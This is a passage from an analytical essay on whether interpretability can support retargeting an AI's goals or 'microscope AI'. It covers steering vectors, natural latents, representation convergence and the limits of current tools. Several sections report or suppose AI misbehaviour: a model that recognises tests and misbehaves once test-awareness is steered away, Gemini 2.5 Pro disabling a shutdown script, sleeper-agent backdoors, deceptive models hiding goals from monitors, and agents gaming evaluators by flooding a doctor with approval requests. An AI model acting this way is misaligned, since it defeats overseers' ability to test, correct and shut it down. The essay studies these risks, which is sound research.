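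Arghal and colleagues also found that a useless object could distract the agent. In some grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Changing the stored location of the goal might not remove such attractions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether researchers should expect to find a goal inside an agent, arguing that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from the agent's interaction with its surroundings even if the agent contains no explicit goal. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes seems to be an example, because it results from the way paths grow. By contrast, researchers found activations that control part of the mouse's attraction to cheese. Retargeting may therefore work for some of a system's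 goals but fail for others because there is nothing to edit.

### Character traits in language models

Most steering of language models aims at character traits. A persona vector is a steering vector for a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from only a written description of the trait.

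Subtracting these vectors can be very effective. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts) on three models. Subtracting a vector while a model wrote its answer reduced the trait's score to below 6% in every case, though the original scores were only 4% to 34%, so there was often little to remove. The answers stayed coherent, except that steering the Llama model away from hallucination reduced its coherence score to 40%.

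The results were weaker when training was pushing the model towards the trait. Preventative steering adds the vector during this training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and removes it afterwards. Without steering, training on examples of the traits raised the scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, the scores were still between 28% and 76% for sycophancy and between 70% and 95% for hallucination.

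The steering also changed behaviour it wasn't aimed at. In the smaller Qwen model, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one safety test from 72% to 4%, although the hallucination score was still 77%. This may be partly because training on hallucinations had weakened the model's refusals and the steering prevented some of that weakening. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, but in the larger Qwen model it raised compliance with unsafe requests on another test from 42% to 59%.

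Coherence and general knowledge hardly changed during preventative steering, so developers who checked only those would have missed the effects on safety. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences are unreliable. The large ones are still a warning for retargeting, because editing one goal could change how a system treats other goals.

A successful edit may not identify what caused the original behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors for roles such as a skeptic or a judge to reduce sycophancy. On average, the selected roles had 68% as much effect as a vector made for sycophancy in one model and 98% as much in another. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector. They may still work through the same mechanism, but their success shows that researchers can change a trait without finding a single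 direction that represents it.

A trait also differs from a goal. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a model steered towards "evil" was given a sentence to continue about a person who discovers a flaw in a system. It wrote about his desire to wreak havoc on the entire world, and the passage scored 90 out of 100 for evil and 88 for coherence. The model could write about a villain, but to learn whether steering had given it a harmful goal, researchers would have to give it a task with several steps, put an obstacle in its way, and see whether it found another way to cause harm.

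### Whether steering is more than prompting

Segerie, who criticised microscope AI, was more positive about retargeting. He called it promising because developers might not have to reverse engineer a whole model, only understand what the maze researchers called its "motivational API", the internal inputs that control what it pursues. But he doubted that steering vectors counted as interpretability or offered much beyond prompt engineering, and he didn't know how anyone could use them reliably against deception.

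The maze study supports his hope to some extent, since the researchers redirected the mouse without understanding most of the network. It also supports his doubt, because moving the real cheese worked better than editing the activations. Moving the cheese controls the mouse from outside, much as a prompt controls a language model.

Early comparisons in language models also favoured prompting. In the tests mentioned earlier, from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), prompting steered models best, and autoencoders did worse than fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning results with autoencoders by choosing and labelling the features more carefully. This was a large improvement for autoencoders, but the fine-tuning results they approached were still worse than those from prompting.

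A prompt may even work by steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took answers that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran them through the model with and without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations shows what the instruction does inside the network. It was large at some words and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a steering method that sets its strength separately for each word:

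h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and training determines w and b. If w · h + b is 3 at one word and −2 at the next, the method adds 3αz to the first and nothing to the second. The method did better than existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of the three benchmarks.

This narrows the gap in performance but strengthens Segerie's point about similarity, since the improvement came from imitating prompts. Steering and prompting still differ in practice. Heyman and Vandeputte note that text hidden in a model's input can override a prompt, and that steering may be more robust to such attacks. Preventative steering can also affect what a model learns during training, which a prompt added afterwards can't do.

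Segerie's question about deception remains open, because these studies didn't test steering on models that were hiding a goal. Steering, like a prompt, might change how such a model behaves in tests but leave its hidden goal intact. Researchers could test this by training a model to pursue a secret goal, much as Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secret facts. One team would then try to retarget the model without knowing the secret goal, and another would test it in situations where that goal conflicts with the new one.

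## Whether the intended goal exists as a concept inside the model

The maze and Heist experiments redirected networks towards things they already represented, such as cheese and keys. Wentworth's plan needs a more abstract target. Developers can make the hospital's agent pursue what a patient's doctor intends only if the agent already has a concept of the doctor's intentions, or at least the parts from which developers could build one.

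The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that the intended goal exists as a concept inside the model. If many different learners arrive at the same high-level concepts as humans, a capable network should have learned most of the concepts people use to describe the world. Some support comes from how babies learn words. They need only a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word.

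Retargeting needs a stronger version of the hypothesis, though, because a network could share thousands of human concepts and still lack the one developers want to use. The concept also has to match the human one in the situations the search will consider, some of which may be unlike anything in training. For example, a rough concept of what doctors want might be enough for predicting the next line of a medical note but too inaccurate for running a hospital ward.

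### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the information in one of its own concepts. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent Λ is natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

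Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that given Λ, one observation provides no further information about the other. The second, redundancy, means that either observation is enough to determine Λ. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. A measurement in either region gives the temperature, and given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide no information about those in the other.

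For a smaller example, suppose a bike is red or blue with equal probability, and X₁ and X₂ are two patches of a photograph of it. Each patch is also light or dark with equal probability, independently of the other. Each patch alone shows the colour, so redundancy holds. Whether the bike is red or blue, each of the four combinations of light and dark has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so mediation holds too.

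Other variables fail one of the conditions. A variable that combines the bike's colour with the first patch's brightness meets the mediation condition, but you can't read that brightness from the second patch. A variable with the same value for every bike trivially meets the redundancy condition, but it doesn't explain why both patches are red half the time, when independent patches would both be red only a quarter of the time.

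Suppose Alice thinks in terms of colour and Bob in terms of paint batches, where batches 1 to 5 are red and 6 to 10 are blue. Anyone who knows the batch can work out the colour. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation like this always exists if Alice's latent is natural, both agents make the same predictions about the two observations, and Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either patch itself as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each patch alone.

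The theorem also tolerates small errors. If Bob's latent leaves ε₁ bits of dependence between the observations, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias is equally likely to take any value. One batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. The coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

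The same formula gives a weaker guarantee for intentions than for colours. Suppose a doctor wants one of two treatments, with equal probability, and has written a note and left a voice message. If each message indicates the right treatment 90% of the time, with independent errors, each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which treatment the doctor wants. Under the theorem, Bob's model could still leave up to 0.94 bits. Knowing nothing would leave 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing here.

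Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large sets, which usually gives much better bounds. If the doctor had the same preference throughout nine notes and nine messages, a majority vote within either set would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and the bound would fall to about 0.02 bits. A doctor's lasting preferences are therefore better candidates for natural latents than what she wanted on one afternoon.

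### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

Natural latents don't always exist. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some feature visible in both accounts for everything they have in common. Many human concepts may not meet that standard even approximately.

The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. Paint batches are easy to sort into two colours, but the function from a network's latents to "what the doctor intends" could be so complicated that nobody could find it. The network might never compute that function, even though it has all the necessary information. Developers would then have to build the concept themselves to retarget the search.

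Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that different minds will use natural latents. A system that has to pass information through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest variable that still supports its predictions, and one that can't rely on any single input should tend to track what many inputs have in common. Natural latents meet both needs, but whether trained networks learn them is an empirical question.

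### Comparing what networks learn

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models.

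Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later found problems with some of the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they showed that several similarity scores rise simply because networks are wider or have more layers to compare. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions to see what scores chance would produce. If the raw score is 0.6 and shuffled captions rarely exceed 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. After the correction, the correlation between one widely used measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

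Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another, not on the overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow. The study joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links even after the correction, so some large-scale structure converges too. The lengths of the links converged much less.

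*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge for retargeting. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. When the collection grew to 15 million, the average overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model's neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Recent language models also did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

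Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Language models matched one another much more closely. When six of them used only captions to rank how similar pictures of the same kind of object were, their rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

It is unclear which comparison better shows how closely a language model's concepts match a person's, since people learn from sight and touch as well as language. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites work by Hosseini and colleagues that links convergence between networks to how well those networks predict brain activity. This is encouraging, but a network could predict average brain activity well and still differ from people in important ways on a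 single concept.

### Reusing concepts across language models

Similarity between language models is useful if it lets researchers find a concept in one model and recognise it in others. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that text embeddings can be translated from one model's format into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. The two formats must therefore share a good deal of structure.

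Sparse autoencoders give more specific evidence. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four language models with about a billion parameters each. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate dictionaries did, and descriptions of its features carried over between models. Training had pushed each model's features to help reconstruct the others' activations, so some of the agreement comes from the method. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

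*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that a shared dictionary also worked for a model not used to train it. When two models read the same text, about 24 of their 32 active features were the same, whether or not the new model was one of the pair. The paper's two example features respond to numbers and nationalities, which are much easier to recognise in text than an intention.

A dictionary can also miss a concept that the network has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting points. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features, and many of the unshared ones were easy to interpret. Developers who found no feature for the doctor's intentions might find one by training another autoencoder. They might also find several versions,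 with no obvious way to tell which one the network uses.

### From objects to intentions

Training strongly favors language models that learn about intentions, because much of what people write is about what someone wants. For example, a model can predict a doctor's next instruction more easily if it represents her aims. Capable models therefore probably have some concept of intention, but it is harder to tell whether that concept is accurate enough to use as a goal.

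*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives one reason for caution. It compares 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Each model's layers were divided at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models encoded the questions in similar ways but then processed them in much less similar ways.

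Networks with random weights scored 0.864 on the same measure, so much of the early similarity may come from the networks' design. Models were also more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved, except in mathematics. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a shared concept is correct.

Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether its answer was right, then applied them to other models. The probes were correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. Removing the information the probes used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. For retargeting, the low accuracy is a bigger problem than the small effect on answers. Developers would connect the concept to the search themselves, but a concept of the doctor's intentions that was barely better than guessing would be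 useless to them.

These experiments involved answering questions, whereas a retargeted agent has to predict the effects of its actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored convergence in models that make such predictions. Networks could have similar representations of a hospital and still represent the effects of closing a ward quite differently.

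"Human values" is an even harder case because people may not share a single concept of them for the model to learn. For example, people disagree about how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. The model could represent each side of that dispute perfectly and still have no single concept that developers could select as the answer.

### A concept too vague to use as a goal

Training makes a network's concepts only as precise as its task requires. Suppose the hospital's model learned about intentions by predicting medical notes. In nearly all the notes, what the doctor wrote matched both what she wanted at the time and what she would have wanted with full information. The model could predict the notes well with one concept that covered all three.

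These differences would matter after retargeting. If a new test result arrives overnight, following the doctor's written instruction might harm the patient, while doing what the doctor would have wanted means overriding that instruction. Researchers sometimes call this the pointer resolution problem. Developers have pointed the search at a concept, but the concept is too vague to determine which of several things they meant. The agent may behave well for months before it meets a case where those meanings conflict.

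Editing the goal doesn't make the model's concept of it more precise, so the agent's behaviour can be only as good as the concept the model already has. Developers could instead make the target part of training at every stage, to encourage the model to learn the relevant distinctions. For example, they could reward it for distinguishing a doctor's hasty instruction from her considered view. But they would have to know the right answers in those cases, and poor examples could train the model to pursue the wrong target more precisely.

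Wentworth expects developers to build the target from several of the model's concepts. This helps with ambiguities they notice, but each concept may have unclear cases of its own.

### Concepts that change or arrive too late

In a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Byrnes supported a similar approach for AI systems whose search was written by human programmers. Developers would find concepts in the world model and set how much the system values each one. He listed several unsolved problems, including which concepts to value and by how much.

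The model's concepts can become unclear as the system keeps learning, and it may also think of plans that would create situations unlike any it has seen. Suppose a hospital's agent has always treated asthma as one disease and then learns to distinguish four types. An instruction to "control a patient's asthma" might now mean relieving the symptoms or treating the underlying type. Even without learning anything new, the agent might consider replacing most appointments with automatic monitoring, which no doctor had ever had an opinion about.

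Natural latents offer a partial answer to the first of these. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use them to build concepts that survive a change of theory, as Newton's account of gravity survives as an approximation within general relativity. A goal written in natural latents could still be recovered from the agent's new concepts. However, the theorem guarantees this only if the old and new models agree in their predictions about the relevant observations, so it does not apply if the agent changed its concepts because the old ones predicted those observations badly.

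Byrnes also pointed out that a system early in training may not yet have the concept people want it to pursue. Wentworth wants to begin retargeting while the search is only partly formed, but a system might learn to plan before it understands people well enough to represent their intentions. Byrnes thought a good sandbox, an environment that limits what the system can affect, might keep people safe during this period.

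Developers usually train a language model to predict text before they use reinforcement learning to make it a better agent, so it can learn a lot about people before it learns to pursue long tasks. An agent trained by trial and error from the start, like the mouse in the maze, lacks this advantage.

### Plans that satisfy only the concept

A precise and stable concept can still fail when a powerful search uses it to score plans. Suppose the agent recognises the doctor's intentions mainly from what she approves. It might find that she stops reading requests and approves everything if it sends her hundreds a day. The concept would give this plan a high score because the predicted records are full of approvals, even though the doctor intended almost none of what she approved.

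More search makes finding such a plan more likely. If one plan in a million gets a falsely high score in this way, a search that looks at 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one, while a search that looks at ten million has a better than 99.99% chance. The search will then choose that plan if its false score is higher than any accurate one. A search guided toward high scores could find it much sooner.

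Turner makes a version of this objection, arguing that developers shouldn't align agents to evaluations of plans at all. An agent that seeks the highest evaluation has a reason to look for mistakes in the evaluator. Improving the evaluator helps only if it stays ahead of the agent's search, which improves as the agent becomes more capable. Turner would prefer an agent that cares about the outcome itself. People who want to help a friend don't usually look for the plan that would best convince them that they had helped.

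This objection is strong if retargeting means making the search look for the plan that the concept scores highest. It is weaker if the search uses the concept to decide which plans to consider, much as concern for a friend brings useful ideas to mind. Nobody knows which of these a learned search would resemble. Developers could also stop the search at the first plan that seems good enough. This would expose fewer of the concept's mistakes but make the agent less capable.

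### Choosing a target that can be wrong

Wentworth guesses that models can express user intention or imitation of humans more easily than human values, which fits the evidence about how concepts form. A language model learns by predicting what people write, so imitation is closest to its original task. Knowing what people intend helps with that task in nearly every conversation, and users can correct a model that misunderstands them. A complete account of human values would seldom improve the model's predictions.

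These targets have drawbacks. An agent that imitated doctors would repeat their mistakes. An agent that followed its user's intentions would need another safeguard against users who want to cause harm, and users have no specific intentions about many consequences of a large plan. So the easier targets are more useful for agents that do limited jobs under supervision than for a system that has to decide what is best for everyone.

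Wentworth would like a target that fails gracefully, something like a basin around corrigibility, where a system that starts close enough to the right target lets people move it closer. Suppose the hospital's agent is wrong about some of the doctor's intentions but right that she wants to hear about surprises and be able to change its instructions. If each correction halves the remaining error, ten corrections reduce it to about a thousandth of the original. An agent that started with a better idea of good treatment but did not accept correction would keep its smaller error indefinitely.

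Success then depends on finding the part of the concept that concerns accepting correction, which may be unusually hard. Researchers can look for a concept of asthma by showing the model texts about asthma and seeing which activations respond. Byrnes warned that this may not work for a system's own intentions, because no particular input corresponds to them. A model might have a clear concept of an assistant in a story who accepts correction, and developers could connect the search to that concept without making the model itself accept correction.

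## How complete interpretability would have to be

When researchers look for something in a network and don't find it, either it isn't there or their tools missed it. How much this uncertainty matters depends on their goal. Suppose the network predicts which patients will return to the hospital. To learn one new fact about why patients return, researchers need to find only that fact. To explain a particular prediction fully, they need to find everything in the network that affects it. To show that the network isn't searching for ways to mislead doctors, they have to rule out a process that could be anywhere in it.

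### What each step needs

Extracting knowledge from a model requires the least complete interpretability. If a network has learned that two blood values rising together predict that a disease will return, doctors can use this even if nobody understands the rest of the network. They can also test it on new patients, so a misreading would mostly waste time. They need to understand more of the network when a missing fact could hurt someone. For example, the network might also have learned that the obvious treatment harms people with weak kidneys, and researchers who studied only the blood values would miss this. A trial would probably reveal the harm, but only if it included such patients.

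In Microscope AI, developers check a model for optimisation before they read knowledge out of it. The check is much more demanding than the reading because it has to show that optimisation is absent. It matters less for a model trained only on protein sequences, since developers have other reasons to expect no dangerous search there.

The first step in retargeting, finding the concept of what the doctor intends, is easier because developers need to identify only one concept, though they have to do so accurately. To find the search, they have to locate every place where the network stores or uses its outermost goal, because any copy they miss could keep influencing the agent. Before deploying the edited agent in the hospital, they also have to rule out anything that could override the new goal, such as a second drive or a late layer that discards good plans.

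The search and its goal might occupy only a small part of the network, but developers can't know that they have found all of that part without knowing something about the rest. A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires arguing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. For retargeting, the question would be whether the network has any other copy of the goal.

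### What weak tools are good for

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah argued that debate loses value gradually as interpretability tools get worse, because debaters can use even weak evidence about each other's thoughts, but that retargeting doesn't degrade this gracefully. He added that, on some assumptions, such evidence might not reduce the most extreme risks at all.

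Better tools would help some steps more than others, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the network contains 40 useful facts, stores its goal in five places, and may contain a hidden search. Suppose also that a tool has the same chance of finding each of these items, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each thing | Useful facts found, on average | Chance of finding all five copies of the goal | Chance of missing a hidden search |
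|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 0.2% | 70% |
| 50% | 20 | 3% | 50% |
| 90% | 36 | 59% | 10% |
| 99% | 40 | 95% | 1% |

The assumption of independence is too pessimistic about retargeting. If the five copies look alike, a tool that finds one will probably find the others, so the tool with a 50% chance of finding each copy could have close to a 50% chance of finding all five, instead of 3%. The developers would still have to know that there were no more than five copies.

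Reading knowledge out of a model is still partly useful with poor interpretability tools, because they find some facts. This holds only if people can test the findings, since some will be false.

An incomplete check for optimisation is useful only if developers will accept evidence instead of proof. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous search. If a tool that catches half of such searches finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the tool catches nine in ten, it falls to about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on what the model could do if the tool missed a search. Developers of a microscope AI can tolerate more doubt than developers of an agent, because they don't let the model act.

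Retargeting can also partly work, as it did with the mouse in the maze. But a partly retargeted hospital agent might be more dangerous than an unedited one if its developers believed the edit had worked and supervised it less.

### How much current tools explain

No single number gives the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, and the numbers they report measure different things. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei writes that researchers at Anthropic, which he runs, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so this could be 3% of the total or less. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in the later review of his own criticisms, cites a figure that autoencoders reconstruct 65% of the variation in activations. He points out that a model rebuilt from those reconstructions would be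 very poor.

Some of what the autoencoders miss is meaningful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. It finds no sign that the error is going away.

One test of interpretability methods replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao writes that every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. He doesn't consider this hopeless, because researchers can measure progress on weaker tests and gradually make them stricter.

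He also gives an example of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. It also left out the network's other main type of layer. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and people can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

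However, the team trained new models to have few connections instead of explaining existing ones. Neurons picked at random from these models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Retargeting an existing agent would require adapting the method to ordinary networks, which Gao thinks is feasible. Microscope AI could use the method more directly, because its developers train a model in order to interpret it and can choose a design that makes this easier. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such designs will become efficient enough for the most capable models, but a model of proteins doesn't have to be among the most capable.

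Results from 2026 are also mixed. The J-space lets researchers see some of the concepts that language models reason with, but much of the models' processing happens elsewhere, so inspecting the J-space alone couldn't rule out a hidden goal. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had yet to interpret, so even a small network can be hard to understand completely.

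### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and announced in March 2025 that it would give them lower priority. The team had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Like Peng and colleagues, the team still considers autoencoders useful for finding unknown concepts, which is closer to what microscope AI needs.

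In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now choose a task that gives measurable feedback and bears on the safety of future AI, then try the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explain the change.

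Anthropic had tested that model for harmful behaviour and found none, but the model had become good at recognising tests. The researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that the vector also contained something that caused misbehaviour directly, but doesn't think this happened here.

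The Sonnet result shows that people can use a model's internals to improve a test without understanding most of the model. It doesn't bring retargeting much closer, because the researchers weakened one tendency and didn't give the model a new goal.

Another of the team's investigations suggests that retargeting could start from a mistaken idea of the old goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that what looked like a drive for self-preservation was confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Developers who searched the network for a survival goal might have spent months looking for something that wasn't there.

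Google DeepMind thinks networks have some legible structure that drives most of their important behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability has made progress on the legible structure but very little on the heuristics. This gap is tolerable for microscope AI, since people can use the legible knowledge and leave the rest. Whether it is tolerable for retargeting depends on where the goal is in the network. If Shah is right that capable systems rely mostly on heuristics tuned to their training, the old goal would be spread through the part that researchers understand least.

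Some newer tools describe activations in words, which might make the messy part easier to read. Activation Oracles, for example, are models that answer questions about another model's internal state. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such an explanation can describe a model as thinking about being evaluated when its activations don't encode that. Relying on such a tool would also require some of the trust in oracles that microscope AI is meant to avoid.

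### Models that hide their goals

A deceptive model might hide its goal from interpretability tools as well as from behavioural tests. A tool's record on ordinary models would then be a poor guide to how well it works on a deceptive one. A tool that catches 90% of the searches in test models might catch none in a model that had learned to avoid it, in which case finding nothing would provide no reassurance.

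*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such concealment is possible in principle. Results from cryptography imply that a deceptive network about the size of GPT-3 could hide its deception from any friendly AI that fits in the universe. But the essay argues that networks produced by training are a special kind of program and are probably far easier to read than this. Similarly, no method can verify every possible piece of software, but engineers do verify important properties of real programs.

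This is a good reason not to treat the worst case as typical, but training could still produce some concealment. Even without perfect encryption, a goal would go undetected if it took a form that current tools don't recognise.

A practical reply is to use the tools almost continuously from the beginning of training, before the model can hide anything. This would fit with Wentworth's plan to retarget the search regularly during training, but it would take a lot of resources. The tools would also have to recognise a partly formed search, which could be harder than recognising a finished one.

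Early inspection can also miss a goal that is active only in certain circumstances. Segerie gives the example of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers train to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. He expects that an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would find no feature for the deception. Anthropic reported, however, that simple probes could detect sleeper agents. Segerie was surprised by how well the probes generalised, and wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had deliberately trained to be harmful.

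Concealment is a bigger problem for retargeting than for microscope AI. If a model used as a microscope has a hidden goal, it can affect people only through what they learn from inspecting it, and they can test much of that. A retargeted agent with a hidden goal has access to the hospital's patients and equipment, and its developers think they have already replaced the goal.

### Arguments about interpretability as a whole

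Many critics of interpretability object specifically to the hope of understanding a network completely. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) compares networks to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and a driver often can't explain why she chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to understand. An explanation that short would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

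This argument is strong against Olah's hope of turning a whole network back into readable code, and against any check that has to rule something out. It also applies to retargeting, because an old goal might affect the model's behavior only in unusual cases. It is much weaker against using microscope AI to learn a single fact.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from past results in the field. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but researchers found in 2020 that the maps barely changed when they replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared with another set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that performed one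 task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The BERT and Chinchilla results matter for both proposals. If researchers identify the doctor's intentions using one hospital's notes, the concept they find might mean something else in another hospital. A microscope user could discover this by testing the finding on new data. Developers who had connected a search to the concept might discover it only when the agent behaved unexpectedly.

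*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the claim that the field has produced no important innovations by citing an early method that helped researchers find a better image classifier in 2013, and later discoveries that led to improvements in language and vision models. These examples show that partial understanding can be useful for improving performance, but they provide little evidence that anyone can extract new knowledge from a network or change its goal.

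Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which is closer to retargeting. It studies and changes patterns across many neurons, and they report that it has made models more honest and edited their values. If developers can find a concept like the doctor's intentions this way, they can complete one step of retargeting without explaining individual neurons, but they would still need to find the model's internal search. Segerie has also become more positive about this approach, and now thinks he was overconfident when he dismissed control through a model's internals as just a new form of prompt engineering.

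He has changed his mind less about enumerating features, which means listing everything a model represents and looking for signs of danger. Even a complete list might not show whether a model is safe, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. This makes it harder to check whether a microscope is safe, since a network that predicts doctors' decisions may have features for planning whether or not it plans anything itself. But it hardly affects reading the network's knowledge, because people can learn from the features they find without a complete list.

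Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Segerie judging research by its foreseeable uses. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before people understood it, and Ngo considers interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. This is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but it doesn't make either proposal more likely to work, because a breakthrough with unpredictable uses might help with something else.

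*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* suggests that high-level behaviour in networks, such as deception, might be understood without modelling most of the simple mechanisms beneath it. Similarly, an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without modelling the crystals in its steel, because such small-scale details affect the whole only through a few properties that she can measure. If networks are like this, it would help retargeting more directly, because developers could work with goals and plans and ignore most of the lower-level detail. The essay calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't claim that it is more likely than not. Even if it is true, proving it for a particular network could be hard.

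### Whether the tools will arrive in time

The same essay presents slow progress as the most serious criticism. Its author thinks very strange and powerful AI will probably arrive before researchers have even crude tools for tracking deception. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious goal of interpretability was probably dead, and that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

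Amodei is more hopeful, but he too describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years, while AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the tools would arrive at least three years after the systems. He suggested that democracies could use a lead of one or two years to let interpretability catch up. Anthropic also set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

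Amodei stresses that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance helps people find more problems. This is true of diagnosis and microscope AI, but finding *most* problems wouldn't be enough to show that a retargeted agent had no trace of its old goal.

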